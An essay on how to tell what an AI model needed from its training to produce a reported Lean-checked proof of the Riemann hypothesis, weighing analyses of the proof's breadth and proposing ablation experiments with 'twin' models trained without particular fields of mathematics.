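Claude can't have recalled a known proof, because nobody had one. Its training data therefore already lacked what the narrowest removal would take out. This places the result above the lowest rung of the ladder of removals, but how far above depends on how close the existing literature had come to the proof. The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem, in which objects called function fields take the place of the whole numbers. If Claude mainly adapted that method, it worked from a solved problem of a similar type, but it went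 much further if it had to invent most of what connects the two settings.

Analyzing the proof can at least show which mathematics it uses. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, traces the hardest estimate to chains of theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, all of which are research-level number theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

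Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure this breadth. He sorted the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and counted the links where one step uses another. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined two fields. Both figures were higher than those for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and for three theorems that humans had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

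These numbers are rough. Zador, who is not a mathematician, had software assign the fields from the names of files and the results in them, and did this less precisely for two of the other proofs. A separate map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, labels the proof's 175,187 files by a different method, and its labels match a language model's reading only about half the time. How a proof is divided into files could also affect the result, because Zador's analysis always counts two steps in the same file as the same field. Splitting a proof into many short files therefore creates more opportunities for links between fields.

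Mathlib is also the library's only direct dependency, so the library has to include proofs of any background results that Mathlib lacks. Some of its breadth may reflect gaps in Mathlib rather than an unusual combination of ideas.

Even a perfect map would show only what the proof depends on logically, not what Claude needed in its training. The proof may use a theorem that Claude could have worked out on its own. Training on papers whose theorems appear nowhere in the proof may also have taught Claude how to search for arguments. And some of the mathematics may have come from Alpöge. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) credits the success partly to Alpöge's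 skill and partly to better models and more computing power, but can't say how much each contributed.

Mathematicians may learn more by reading the argument closely. When Claude produced an earlier result about the zeta function, two mathematicians at Anthropic, including Alpöge, examined how it related to previous work. Doing the same for this proof will take longer. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't make sense of Alpöge's short outline, and Torres reports that written versions of the full argument exceeded 250,000 pages. Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, while the Lean and Mathlib communities expect it to contain new ideas. Both could be right, since combining old tools can be a new idea.

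To find out what Claude needed, researchers would have to train a twin. What the twin should lack depends on the claim:

| Removed from the twin's training | What a proof by the twin would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stepanov's method and later versions of it | The model can do without the closest known argument | Textbooks, lecture notes and model-written text explain it in many forms |
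| Research on theta lifts | The model can develop a central tool or find a way around it | The subject overlaps with much of modern number theory |
| Research in fields far from number theory | The proof doesn't depend on unusually broad reading | The same ideas appear in several fields under different names |
| All number theory research since about 1970 | The model can rebuild decades of work from older foundations | The removal takes away much of the practice in advanced proof as well |

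The third removal would test Zador's explanation that a search across the whole of mathematics requires an AI trained on every part of it. If a twin trained without several distant fields found a proof as easily as the original, that would count against the explanation.

The twin would also need the same help. Alpöge knows the mathematics the researchers would remove, and he now knows the proof, so his prompts could supply the missing ideas. Researchers would have to fix the prompts in advance or let the models work alone. They would also have to exclude everything written about the proof since its release.

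One failure by the twin would prove little. Suppose the original model had a 20% chance of finding a proof in a project of this length. An equally capable twin would fail its first attempt 80% of the time, and the chance of it failing every attempt would drop below 5% only after 14 attempts. Torres describes the actual project as months of work.

Smaller problems would give a more practical test. Researchers could randomly select intermediate results from the proof, give both twins everything that comes before each result, and count how many each twin can prove. Lean could check the answers automatically, and thousands of items would give much more information than a single success or failure. This would measure whether the twins can carry out the steps, but not whether either could have chosen which steps to take, which may have been the hardest part.

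Nobody appears to have published such an ablation for Claude or any other model that has solved a famous open problem. Only the developers have the training data and computing power to attempt one, and even they would find it easier to start with a smaller model and a less difficult theorem.
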